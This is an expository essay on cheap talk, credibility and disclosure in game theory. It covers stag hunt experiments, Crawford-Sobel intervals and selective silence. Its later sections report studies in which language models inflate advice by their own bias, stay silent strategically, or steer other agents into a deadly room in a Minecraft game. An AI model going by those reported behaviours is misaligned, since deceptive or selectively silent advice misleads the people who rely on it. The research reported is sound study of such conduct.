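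When speakers chose their action before announcing it, 84 of the 147 announcements of "stag" were true, or 57%, although Charness's summary gives 52%. Of the 95 speakers who had chosen rabbits, 63 announced "stag", much as Aumann's argument predicts. The other 32 admitted to rabbits, and all their partners hunted rabbits too. Aumann's argument does not account for these admissions, which saved the listeners from hunting stag alone.

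The evidence on the action-first order is weaker than the table suggests. It comes from only six groups: two hunted stag almost always, two soon hunted almost nothing but rabbits, and two stayed mixed. Charness could not distinguish these results statistically from play without messages, but with so few groups and such varied behaviour, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The message wording also differed, since students who spoke first ticked "I intend to play", while those who had already chosen ticked "I indicate that my play is". Even so, the difference between the two orders was statistically significant.

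### Why the order matters

Suppose Artemis has already laid her rabbit snares when she meets Calliope. Nothing she says can now change what she is hunting, so she only has to consider what she wants Calliope to do, which is to go after the stag. She is like the low-ability Sally in the second hiring game, who wanted the demanding job whatever her ability. Calliope knows that Artemis would say she was hunting the stag whichever animal she had chosen.

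If Artemis speaks before choosing what to hunt, her announcement affects which plan is best for her. If she says "stag" and expects Calliope to believe her, she hunts stag, because she expects 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits. If she says "rabbits" and expects to be believed, she hunts rabbits, because she expects 7 from rabbits and 0 from stag. She will therefore do what she announces if she expects Calliope to believe it, and she prefers to announce "stag". She would break her word only if she thought Calliope was too unlikely to act on it.

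Ordinary game theory has trouble expressing this difference because it treats the speaker as one player whose single strategy combines a message and an action. Zultan (2013), in *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture*, divides the speaker into two selves, one that sends the message and one that acts. When the message comes first, the acting self takes it as given and responds to what the listener will now do, and the game has an equilibrium in which the message is fully informative. When the action comes first, the sending self would say "stag" whichever action had been chosen, so no equilibrium transmits any information.

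An agent that computes a move, announces it and can then replan falls somewhere between Charness's two treatments. It already has a plan when it speaks, but it hasn't yet acted on it.

### How much a shared language can settle

Zultan shows that honest talk is possible when the message comes first, but not that it will occur or lead both hunters to the stag. Schlag and Vida (2020) point out in *Believing When Credible* that his model has another informative equilibrium. After one message, both hunters randomize, hunting the stag with probability 7/8 and earning 7.875 on average. After the other, both hunt rabbits. The messages affect what the hunters do, but the hunters still average less than 9.

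Schlag and Vida propose their own theory, meant to predict what talk will achieve. The speaker first makes clear what she might have said, which they call choosing a language. A language divides her possible actions into groups, and a message names one group. In the stag hunt, she can either distinguish "stag" from "rabbits" or use a single message that covers both, which amounts to saying nothing. A language is credible if, in some equilibrium, every message in it would be true and the listener would believe it. They then assume that listeners believe any message from a credible language.

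When Artemis talks about what she will do, the language that separates "stag" from "rabbits" is credible, since either message would come true if Calliope believed it. Artemis can say "stag" and count on a payoff of 9, and every equilibrium of the kind Schlag and Vida study leads to the stag. Calliope can infer the plan even from a vague message, as long as both know that Artemis could have credibly announced "stag". When Artemis talks about what she has already done, the same language is no longer credible, because a hunter who had chosen rabbits would also say "stag". Only the uninformative language is still credible, so talk doesn't rule anything out. Schlag and Vida note that these predictions match Charness's findings.

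Speaking before acting does not always work better than speaking afterward. Schlag and Vida describe a game in which the players' interests agree completely, and the best outcome gives each of them a payoff of 5. The game has two other, worse equilibria, in which the speaker chooses among her actions at random. In all three equilibria, she takes the action that leads to the best outcome at least some of the time. She therefore cannot credibly say that she won't take it, and under the theory, announcing that she will take it loses its effect without a credible alternative. Telling the other player what she has already done works well, because she has no reason to lie about it.

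This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that listeners believe whatever they can. Under a weaker assumption, Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, sides with Aumann. Lo assumes that both players understand the words in the same way but lets the listener ignore them. The players then repeatedly discard any strategy that can never do better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, until no such strategy remains.

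One of Lo's examples is an investment game with the same structure as the stag hunt. A speaker who plans to invest wants the listener to invest, and so does a speaker who doesn't, so both would say "invest" rather than "not". The listener therefore learns nothing from the message, no further strategy can be eliminated, and every outcome remains possible. When two people would rather spend the evening together but disagree about where, the announcement "I will go to the opera" meets both conditions. The same process of elimination leaves only the outcome the speaker prefers, in which both go to the opera. Lo proves that talk guarantees coordination whenever a game satisfies both conditions.

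These theories conflict less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions about the listener. Lo asks what talk can guarantee even if the listener might ignore it, while Schlag and Vida ask what it will achieve if the listener is disposed to believe it. Which theory better describes a stag hunt depends on how inclined the listener is to believe the speaker.

### Changing the payoffs

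Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, varied the incentive to mislead while keeping the order of talk and action fixed. Students in Manchester played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In the sessions with talk, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" at the same time, saw each other's announcements, and then chose. The games were versions of the stag hunt with neutral labels for the actions. In all of them, two stag hunters got 1,000 points each and a lone stag hunter got nothing.

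| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting rabbits while the other hunts rabbits | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Hunting rabbits while the other hunts stag | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Times both players announced "stag" | 148 | 130 | 25 |
| Times both then hunted stag | 137 (93%) | 32 (25%) | 18 (72%) |

In Game I, a player who plans to hunt rabbits gets 800 whatever the other player hunts, so she has nothing to gain by misleading them. In Game II, which is Aumann's case, she gains 200 if the other player hunts the stag. In Game III, she loses 200 if the other player hunts the stag, so she has a reason to be truthful.

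Without talk, the students behaved much the same in Games I and II and mostly settled on rabbits. With talk, their announcements were also similar in the two games, and over 80% were "stag". But students who had announced "stag" then hunted it 87% of the time in Game I and 45% of the time in Game II. Most of those who broke their word in Game I, but only about a quarter in Game II, were reacting to an opponent who had announced "rabbits".

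Talk raised the share of pairs who both hunted stag in Game II from 5.5% to 18.5%. But the share in which one player hunted stag and the other hunted rabbits also rose, from 27% to 47%. Some students earned nothing because they trusted an agreement that their partners broke.

In Game III, students mostly kept their agreements, as Aumann's view would suggest, but fewer than half of the announcements were "stag". Hunting rabbits together was worth 900 points, and many students used the talk to agree on that instead, so credible announcements do not always lead to the best outcome.

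The results of Game II are hard to reconcile with Charness's message-first result. In the harshest of Charness's versions, as in Game II, a player should hunt stag only if she thinks her partner is at least 7/8 likely to do the same. Yet Charness's speakers did what they had announced 94% of the time, while players in Game II who had both announced "stag" hunted it about half the time. Charness suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that a message on paper may carry more weight than one on a screen, or that the Barcelona students may have expected more of each other.

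The first of these explanations does not fit well with an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Charness describes. It used the same payoff structure as Game I, and pairs reached the best outcome in 53% of cases when one player spoke and 90% when both did. The payoffs may also have mattered. A rabbit hunter who misled her partner gained 10 pesetas in Barcelona, where the best payoff was 90, and 200 points in Manchester, where the best payoff was 1,000. Relative to the best payoff, the temptation was nearly twice as large in Manchester.

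Together, these experiments suggest that an announcement that fails the self-signalling test is vulnerable but not worthless. A listener has to judge how many speakers would take advantage, and that proportion differed greatly between Barcelona and Manchester.

### Words against past actions

When an announcement fails one of the tests, the listener may be able to look at what the speaker did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared announcements with past actions as evidence. Students played ten rounds each of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and the game of Chicken, with a new partner each round. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced an intended action. In others, the computer showed one player what her partner had done in the previous round against somebody else. In a third set of sessions, players received neither kind of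 information.

Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt resembled Game I in the Manchester experiment, since hunting rabbits paid 55 whatever the other player did. They therefore expected messages to be credible. In Chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and worst if both stand firm. "I will stand firm" is self-committing, because if the other player believes it and gives way, the speaker gains by standing firm. It isn't self-signalling, because a player who plans to give way would also like the other to give way.

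| | Announcement matched the action taken | Previous action matched the action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 62.8% | 71.7% |
| Chicken | 54.4% | 66.7% |

Announcements were a better guide than past behaviour in the stag hunt, but a worse one in the other two games. In Chicken, only 43% of players who announced that they would stand firm did so. In the stag hunt, pairs coordinated on one of the two equilibria 84% of the time with announcements, 67% when they could see past actions, and 51% with neither. Duffy and Feltovich ran only three to five sessions for each combination of game and information, so the ranking across games is more reliable than any single gap between words and actions.

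Duffy and Feltovich's results for the prisoner's dilemma fit the tests least well. A promise to cooperate fails both tests in that game, yet speakers kept about half of their promises, and listeners cooperated 50% of the time after a promise, compared with 16% after a warning of defection. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, speakers had kept about one promise in ten. Defecting against a cooperative partner raised a player's payoff from 70 to 80 in Duffy and Feltovich's version, and from 90 to 120 in Charness's. A promise still gave the listener some information about what the speaker would do, but a listener who cared only about her own payoff would have defected whatever she heard.

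## How much an announcement can convey when interests partly differ

Artemis can't tell a half-truth when she announces "stag" or "rabbits", because she either means to hunt the stag or doesn't. But many announcements concern an amount, such as how hard the speaker will work or how many troops she will send. She may then want the listener to believe something near the truth but not exactly it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a speaker can convey. Its model deals with a private fact that the speaker can't change, so it needs some adjustment to apply to plans.

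Farrell and Rabin explain the idea with a third version of the hiring game. Sally's ability can now fall anywhere on a scale, and Rayco sets her pay and the demands of her job according to how able it thinks she is. She wants to seem somewhat more able than she is, to earn more, but not so able that she gets a job she can't handle.

Suppose Sally's ability $\theta$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let $a$ be the level of the job Rayco gives her. Rayco loses $(a-\theta)^2$ and Sally loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so doubling an error quadruples the loss. Here $b$ is Sally's bias, and both of them know $b$. If her ability is 0.4 and her bias is 0.10, Rayco wants to give her a job at level 0.4 and she wants one at level 0.5.

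If Rayco believed exact figures, Sally would claim 0.5. If it subtracted 0.1 from whatever she said, she would claim 0.6, and a larger discount would lead to a larger claim. Farrell and Rabin argue that she can still say something credible, because talk can convey information without conveying a precise meaning.

Suppose instead that Rayco understands only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". It responds to each with a job at the average ability level of the people who would send it, which is 0.15 for the lower message and 0.65 for the higher one. If Sally's ability is 0.25, she wants a job at level 0.35. She would like to exaggerate a little, but the higher message would put her 0.30 above that level, while the lower one leaves her only 0.20 below it, so she tells the truth.

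### Where the cuts fall

The cut has to be at 0.3 because a speaker exactly at a cut must be indifferent between the messages on either side. Otherwise, people just beside her would prefer the wrong message. With $N$ messages, write the cuts as $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$. Rayco's response to the message for interval $j$ is its midpoint, $a_j=(t_{j-1}+t_j)/2$. A speaker at the cut $t_j$ wants a job at $t_j+b$, so that level must lie halfway between the two jobs she could get:

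$$t_j+b=\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2}=\frac{t_{j-1}+2t_j+t_{j+1}}{4}.$$

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ wider than the one below it. If the lowest has length $\ell$, the lengths must add up to the whole scale:

$$N\ell+2N(N-1)b=1.$$

Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2N(N-1)b<1$. The table gives the finest division each bias allows. An average loss of 0 for Rayco would mean that it always knew Sally's ability.

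| Bias $b$ | Most intervals | Cuts | Rayco's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With one interval, every speaker sends the same message, which is called babbling. With more than one, low claims are more precise than high ones. At a bias of 0.05, the lowest message places Sally's ability in a band 0.133 wide, while the highest covers more than half the scale. This makes sense for a speaker who is known to want to look good.

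Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibrium takes this form for a much wider class of preferences: the speaker reveals only which interval contains the fact. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, and the theorem stands. Equilibria also exist with every smaller number of intervals, down to a single interval, which is babbling. In the quadratic case, before Sally learns her ability, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, because her average loss always exceeds Rayco's by $b^2$.

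There is also a reason to expect the finest division. Chen, Kartik and Sobel ask whether the least able speaker would want to confess her ability if she could, as Wolitzky explains in his MIT lecture. Suppose Sally has ability 0 and a bias of 0.10, so she wants a job at 0.1. If Rayco ignored all talk and offered everybody a job at 0.5, she would rather confess and get a job at 0. With two intervals, the finest division possible at this bias, she gets 0.15, which she prefers to 0. In this model, only the finest division removes the wish to confess.

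Everything Sally says in the two-interval equilibrium is true, but "My ability is above 0.3" is vaguer than Rayco would like. A rule against false statements would therefore not require her to say anything different, though it might change what Rayco infers from her vagueness.

A binding rule to report the exact figure would help both of them, whereas guaranteed sincerity had no value at the border. At a bias of 0.10, Rayco's loss would fall to zero, and Sally's would fall from 0.041 to 0.01. She can't get this result by talk alone, because once she knows her ability, she wants to report a higher figure.

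Talk can also be partially informative when the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so a claim that both goods are excellent isn't credible. But the seller can credibly say which is better, because there is nothing to gain by steering the buyer to the worse one. Saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off too.

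### From facts to plans

Suppose Susan tells Roberto how much effort she will put into their joint project, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all she has). Roberto wants to prepare for exactly as much effort as she will put in, and Susan would like him to prepare for slightly more. This is like Sally's case, with effort in place of ability, except that Susan can choose her effort level again after Roberto has prepared.

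If Susan has Sally's payoffs, that freedom prevents any communication. With a bias of 0.10, she is happiest when Roberto has prepared for 0.10 more effort than she makes. If he prepares for 0.7, her best effort is 0.6. If he foresees this and prepares for 0.6, her best effort is 0.5. The only equilibrium is no effort and no preparation, and this holds for any positive bias.

Intervals like Sally's can remain credible if Susan's effort depends on something that Roberto can't see and doesn't affect, such as the hours her other work leaves free. Her announcement then simply reports her schedule, and Roberto may be able to believe "less than 30% of my time" but not "22%". Many real plans fall between these cases, because the speaker has private reasons for doing a certain amount but also cares how the listener responds. Roberto then has to ask both whether Susan's announcement is self-committing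 and whether she would exaggerate.

The assumption that every value is equally likely also means something different here. Susan chose her plan rather than drawing it at random, so the assumption has to describe Roberto's expectations about what people in her position tend to choose.

Plans often come in a few distinct levels, which makes honesty easier because the speaker can't shade the truth by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible values, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the bias were 0.10, a speaker at 1/4 would want the listener to choose 0.35, which is closer to 1/4 than to 1/2, so she would have no reason to lie. Full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 1/8. It fails at 3/16, the bias Wolitzky uses, because a speaker at 0 can then get within 1/16 of what she wants by claiming to be at 1/4.

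### Discounting a sincere report

Even a sincere speaker may change her plan after announcing it. A listener can estimate how much to allow for this with a simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result.

Susan's plan $t$ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and she always reports it exactly. With probability $r$, something unrelated to Roberto then makes her drop the plan and pick a new level at random from the whole scale. Roberto has only her report to go on. With quadratic losses, his best response is to prepare for her average effort:

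$$a=(1-r)\,t+\frac{r}{2}.$$

If Susan revises one plan in five and announces 0.9, Roberto should prepare for 0.82. If she announces 0.1, he should prepare for 0.18. In each case he adjusts her report toward the middle of the scale, which is what he would prepare for without a report. If she always revises, he should ignore her reports, even though they are sincere.

Roberto's average loss is $\left(1-(1-r)^2\right)/12$, compared with $1/12$ if he hears nothing, so a sincere report removes a share $(1-r)^2$ of the loss. That is 64% if Susan revises a fifth of her plans and 25% if she revises half. Sally's two vague messages at a bias of 0.10 removed 63%. So a listener can learn about as much from a biased speaker who is vague about a fixed fact as from a sincere one who revises one plan in five. If Roberto takes Susan's reports at face value, his average loss is $r/6$. Once she revises more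 than half her plans, he would do better to ignore her reports than to take them at face value.

The prospect of revision also reduces how much a biased speaker can convey. Suppose Susan no longer has to be sincere, and wants Roberto to prepare for $b$ more than she finally does. He discounts her words, so raising her announcement moves him by less, but she still wants to mislead him by the same amount. The cuts are then those for a bias of $b/(1-r)$. With $b$ at 0.10, the cut falls from 0.3 to 0.25 when one plan in five is revised ($r = 0.2$). When three in five are revised ($r = 0.6$), only babbling is left.

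How often agents switch actions may depend on whether they talk. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of four simple games. In half of the matches, each model sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. On average, models switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

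Qwen and Granite, two of the four models, account for most of this drop in switching. Without messages, both switched in more than 90% of rounds, and messages reduced their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points. The reductions for Gemma and Falcon were 14.5 and 8.3 points, and in five combinations of model, game and setting, messages made behaviour less stable. Lorè and colleagues measured whether a model repeated its last action, not whether it did what it had announced.

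The discount formula also requires that revisions not depend on what the listener does. At the border, the negotiator changed its plan because the partner had lowered its guard. A partner that estimated $r$ from the negotiator's dealings with guarded neighbours would have judged it a reliable ally and set the discount far too low.

### What a longer conversation adds

In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) proved that long conversations can achieve more than a single message even when only one side has information to give, as when Rayco has nothing to tell Sally about her own ability. The uninformed party helps by creating uncertainty about how the conversation will go.

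In a *jointly controlled lottery*, Sally and Rayco each name a whole number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, add the two and keep the last two digits. If either of them picks at random, every result is equally likely, so the other can't rig it.

Wolitzky uses such a lottery in an example based on work by Krishna and Morgan, with Sally's bias at 0.10:

1. Sally says whether her ability is below or above 0.2. If it is below, Rayco gives her a job at 0.1.
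2. If it is above, they hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9. If it fails, the talk ends and Rayco gives her a job at 0.6.
3. If it succeeds, Sally says whether her ability is below or above 0.4, and Rayco gives her a job at 0.3 or 0.7.

If Sally's ability is exactly 0.2, she wants a job at 0.3. If she says "below", she gets a job at 0.1 and loses 0.04. If she says "above", she loses nothing if the lottery succeeds and 0.09 if it fails. The chance of failure is 4/9, so her average loss is again 0.04 and she is indifferent, as a speaker at the cut between two intervals must be. Without the lottery she would always say "above", and there could not be three intervals. The risk of getting stuck in a job well above their ability keeps less able speakers from falsely saying "above".

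Rayco's average loss falls by only about 3%, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Wolitzky reports a result by Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani that no amount of talk can do better when the bias is below 1/8, even with a trusted mediator who decides what to pass on. Extended talk matters more when interests are further apart. Krishna and Morgan found a different arrangement that beats the best single message for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, including some at which a single message conveys nothing.

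Random interference with messages can help in some of the same ways as a lottery. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura found that a small chance of messages going astray improves the outcome for almost every level of bias. The noise makes each message less informative, but it also weakens the speaker's reasons to exaggerate, and at the right level the second effect outweighs the first. Susan's random revisions don't have this benefit, because they change what she does and not just what Roberto hears.

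Even whether the conversation has a deadline can matter. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, recalls her example of an employer who doesn't know which tasks a job candidate likes. Whatever his tastes, the candidate does far better in a conversation that eventually ends but has no fixed limit than in one with a set number of rounds. These results often require both sides to speak at once, which Aumann and Hart acknowledge is not "polite talk".

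Golosov and co-authors showed in 2014 that a speaker can eventually reveal everything if she sends several messages and the listener acts after each one, even with a bias that rules this out in a single exchange. Her early messages group very different facts together, and her later ones separate them. Along the way, the listener takes actions that make honesty worthwhile for her, because she will stop informing him if he doesn't. The speaker doesn't need a reputation for honesty, since the arrangement relies on what each still wants from the other.

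In all of these models the private fact stays the same while the parties talk, so a listener can combine what he learns in the first and third rounds. If the speaker replans after every message, her first answer may describe a plan she has abandoned by the third, so extra rounds can make her earlier answers out of date instead of more precise.

### Language models as advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turned the uniform, quadratic model into a test for language models. The prompt gave the language model the true value, its own bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message to the listener. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some told the language model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty.

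Four of the eight models were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With further variations, the experiment produced 39,569 messages.

The listener was a program that learned which true values went with each model's messages. The researchers then scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Their averages exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required format too often.

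| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The theory predicts that the models would reveal less as their bias grew, and they did, but they always revealed far more than is possible in equilibrium. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

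However, the models typically announced the true value plus their bias, rather than the true value itself. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would announce 0.52 when the true value was 0.40. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. Such an announcement is false, but a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value. High scores on this test therefore measure how much a listener could work out, not whether the models were sincere.

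When the researchers also told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, depending on the bias. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the four chat models essentially never did.

The researchers next gave the models an impossible figure for the number of intervals, to test whether they were calculating the intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. The correct answers under the true hint could therefore have come from either calculation or a formula remembered from training.

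Naming intervals usually left the models worse off, with the hint raising their losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The listener had already learned the pattern in each model's messages, so it could undo any constant exaggeration, and vagueness only added errors that hurt both sides. At a bias of 0.12, the speaker's average loss is 0.014 if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it keeps to the two equilibrium intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness helps.

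Adding the bias to the true value gained the models nothing against this listener, but it is the best strategy against one who believes every number. That listener would choose 0.52 when the truth was 0.40, as the speaker wanted. A user who doesn't know an adviser's bias is in much the same position, and the adviser's message to them would be precise and confidently stated, but wrong by the full amount of the bias.

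## What silence reveals when false statements are ruled out

An adviser that adds its bias to every figure makes false statements. Suppose instead that developers had trained an agent never to misstate its current plan, and that everyone dealing with it knew this. Its announcements would no longer be cheap talk, which a speaker can make whatever it plans. The agent could say "I plan to attack with no units" only if that were its plan, so the statement would be evidence of the plan.

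The agent could still say nothing, say something vague, or wait to speak until it had a plan the listener would like. *Selective silence* means saying only true things but choosing which of them to say, and when. Cicero's designers gave it a filter with a similar effect, which held back messages likely to hurt its position in the game. What an agent gains from selective silence depends on how listeners interpret it.

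### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose the negotiator at the border plans to attack with 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, all equally likely, and will carry out whatever plan it has. The partner posts as many guards as the number of attackers it expects on average, and the negotiator wants as few guards as possible. If the negotiator never spoke, the partner would post 1.5. But silence doesn't last:

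1. A negotiator planning to send 0 units says so, and the partner posts no guards. Silence now leaves 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2.
2. A negotiator planning to send 1 unit therefore prefers to say so and face 1 guard instead of 2. Silence now leaves 2 or 3, an average of 2.5.
3. A negotiator planning to send 2 units speaks as well, to face 2 guards instead of 2.5. Silence now means 3.

A negotiator planning to send 3 units faces 3 guards whether or not it speaks. Economists call this process *unraveling*, though some also use the word for how cooperation can collapse backwards from a known last round.

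Vague statements don't hide information either. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, listeners should take "I will send at most two units" to mean exactly two.

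Grossman asked what a legal duty to disclose would add to a law against lying. His argument implies that it would add nothing where sellers can cheaply prove what they say and buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. The game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful, which Milgrom rules out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, however unexpected. That requirement wouldn't eliminate babbling in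 cheap talk, where a listener who expects noise has no reason to respond to it. It works here because reports must be true, so a precise report gives the buyer information he can use.

### Where the argument can fail

The partner has to trust what the negotiator says about its plan, whereas Grossman's buyers can count the apples after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee. The partner later sees how many units attack, but not how many the negotiator planned to send when it spoke. If the negotiator says "I plan to send none" and then attacks, it might have lied or changed its mind. The partner's trust therefore has to rest on what it knows about how developers trained and tested the negotiator.

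The partner must also notice what the negotiator has left out. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers only that the rest are no better than the least favourable one he reported. A negotiator with troops on ten borders and time to discuss three would describe the three most peaceful.

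Silence is harder to interpret if the negotiator has another reason for it. By telling one neighbour that no troops are coming, the negotiator may reveal to another where the border is empty. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, describes a similar problem for a firm whose good news pleases investors but may also attract a competitor. In a model by Darrough and Stoughton, the firm discloses everything if the competitor will probably enter the market anyway, but may stay silent if its news could change the competitor's decision.

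Even a fixed burden on disclosure stops the unraveling early. In Smith's example, students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Without the burden, they all disclose. But suppose disclosing is as bad for a student as a 0.3 drop in how employers rate her. Students below 2.6 then stay silent, and employers assume that silent students average 2.3. A student with exactly 2.6 is indifferent, because disclosing leaves her with 2.6 minus 0.3, which is also 2.3.

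*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines many such obstacles into a single random cost or benefit of disclosure that only the speaker knows. Uncertainty about this cost can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically, so a listener can't always assume that a silent firm is hiding the worst.

### When there may be nothing to tell

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In the version Smith teaches, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager without any can't prove that they have none. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

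Suppose the negotiator has no settled plan half the time. It then says nothing and later sends 0, 1, 2 or 3 units with equal probability. If every negotiator with a plan disclosed it, silence would mean that there was no plan, and the partner would post 1.5 guards. A negotiator planning to send 2 or 3 units would rather face 1.5 guards, so it stays silent too. The partner has to allow for this:

$$\text{expected attack after silence}=\frac{\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac18(2)+\tfrac18(3)}{\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac18}\approx 1.83.$$

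A negotiator planning to send 1 unit still speaks, because 1 is less than 1.83, and one planning to send 2 stays silent. Nobody wants to change, so this is an equilibrium.

The partner's estimate is right on average, but when 3 units arrive it is 1.17 guards short. The undecided negotiator also suffers, because it faces 1.83 guards instead of the 1.5 it would face if the partner knew it had no plan. How much silence can hide depends on how often there really is no plan:

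| Chance that there is no settled plan | Plans the negotiator keeps quiet about | Attack the partner expects after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2.54 |
| 25% | 3 | 2.14 |
| 50% | 2 and 3 | 1.83 |
| 90% | 2 and 3 | 1.55 |

A small doubt does only a little damage. A negotiator planning a smaller attack than average always says so, however large the doubt. This matches a general result in Smith's lecture.

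Dye's obstacle disappears if an undecided speaker can credibly say, "I have no settled plan." The speaker would then face 1.5 guards instead of 1.83, so it would speak. Only negotiators planning to send 2 or 3 units would stay silent, and the unraveling would start again. A rule against false statements therefore achieves more if it also covers claims about whether the speaker has a plan.

That is hard to apply to an agent that recomputes its move after every message. It always has a current plan, so "I have no plan" would be false. It would have to say how likely its plan is to change, and listeners would need to be able to trust that statement too.

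### How suspicious listeners are

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Silence therefore worked for the senders, and they were not making a mistake by withholding. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

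The border example shows how such trust can hurt a partner. Suppose the negotiator always has a settled plan, but three partners in four take silence to mean an average attack of 1.5 units. The fourth interprets silence correctly, and the negotiator can't tell which kind of partner it faces. If negotiators planning to send 2 or 3 units stay silent, the correct interpretation is 2.5, so a silent negotiator faces 1.75 guards on average. That is fewer than 2, so both kinds of negotiator do better to stay silent. A trusting partner ends up one guard short on average.

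Some evidence also comes from language models, though in settings where they were free to lie. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four AI agents in a Minecraft world with three food rooms and one "death room". An agent scores 2 for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, 0 if three or more go there, and −1 for entering the death room. One agent learns which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

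Across eight frontier models, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, under a broad definition that includes silence. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent.

Casey and colleagues put only one of the 392 runs in their category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Each run got a single label, so other runs may also have contained false statements. A proposal such as "you take the blue room" is neither true nor false, so a ban on false statements wouldn't stop an agent from making it.

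When the experimenters told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. This fits Dye's model, in which silence looks worse once listeners know there is something to tell. However, the informed agent saw the same message, which may simply have prompted it to share what it knew.

Other agents often challenged honest warnings, and those that did entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't. Their doubt was reasonable because the game allowed lying, but it would have had no basis if they had known that the informed agent couldn't lie.

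*Used Car Salesbots* found a similar mixture of evasive speakers and trusting listeners among bargaining models. A language model acting as judge scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 1 for statements that were misleading but technically true and 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both sides' price limits, that side's honesty score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, and outright lies were rare. The uninformed side scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

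### When another question undoes the first answer

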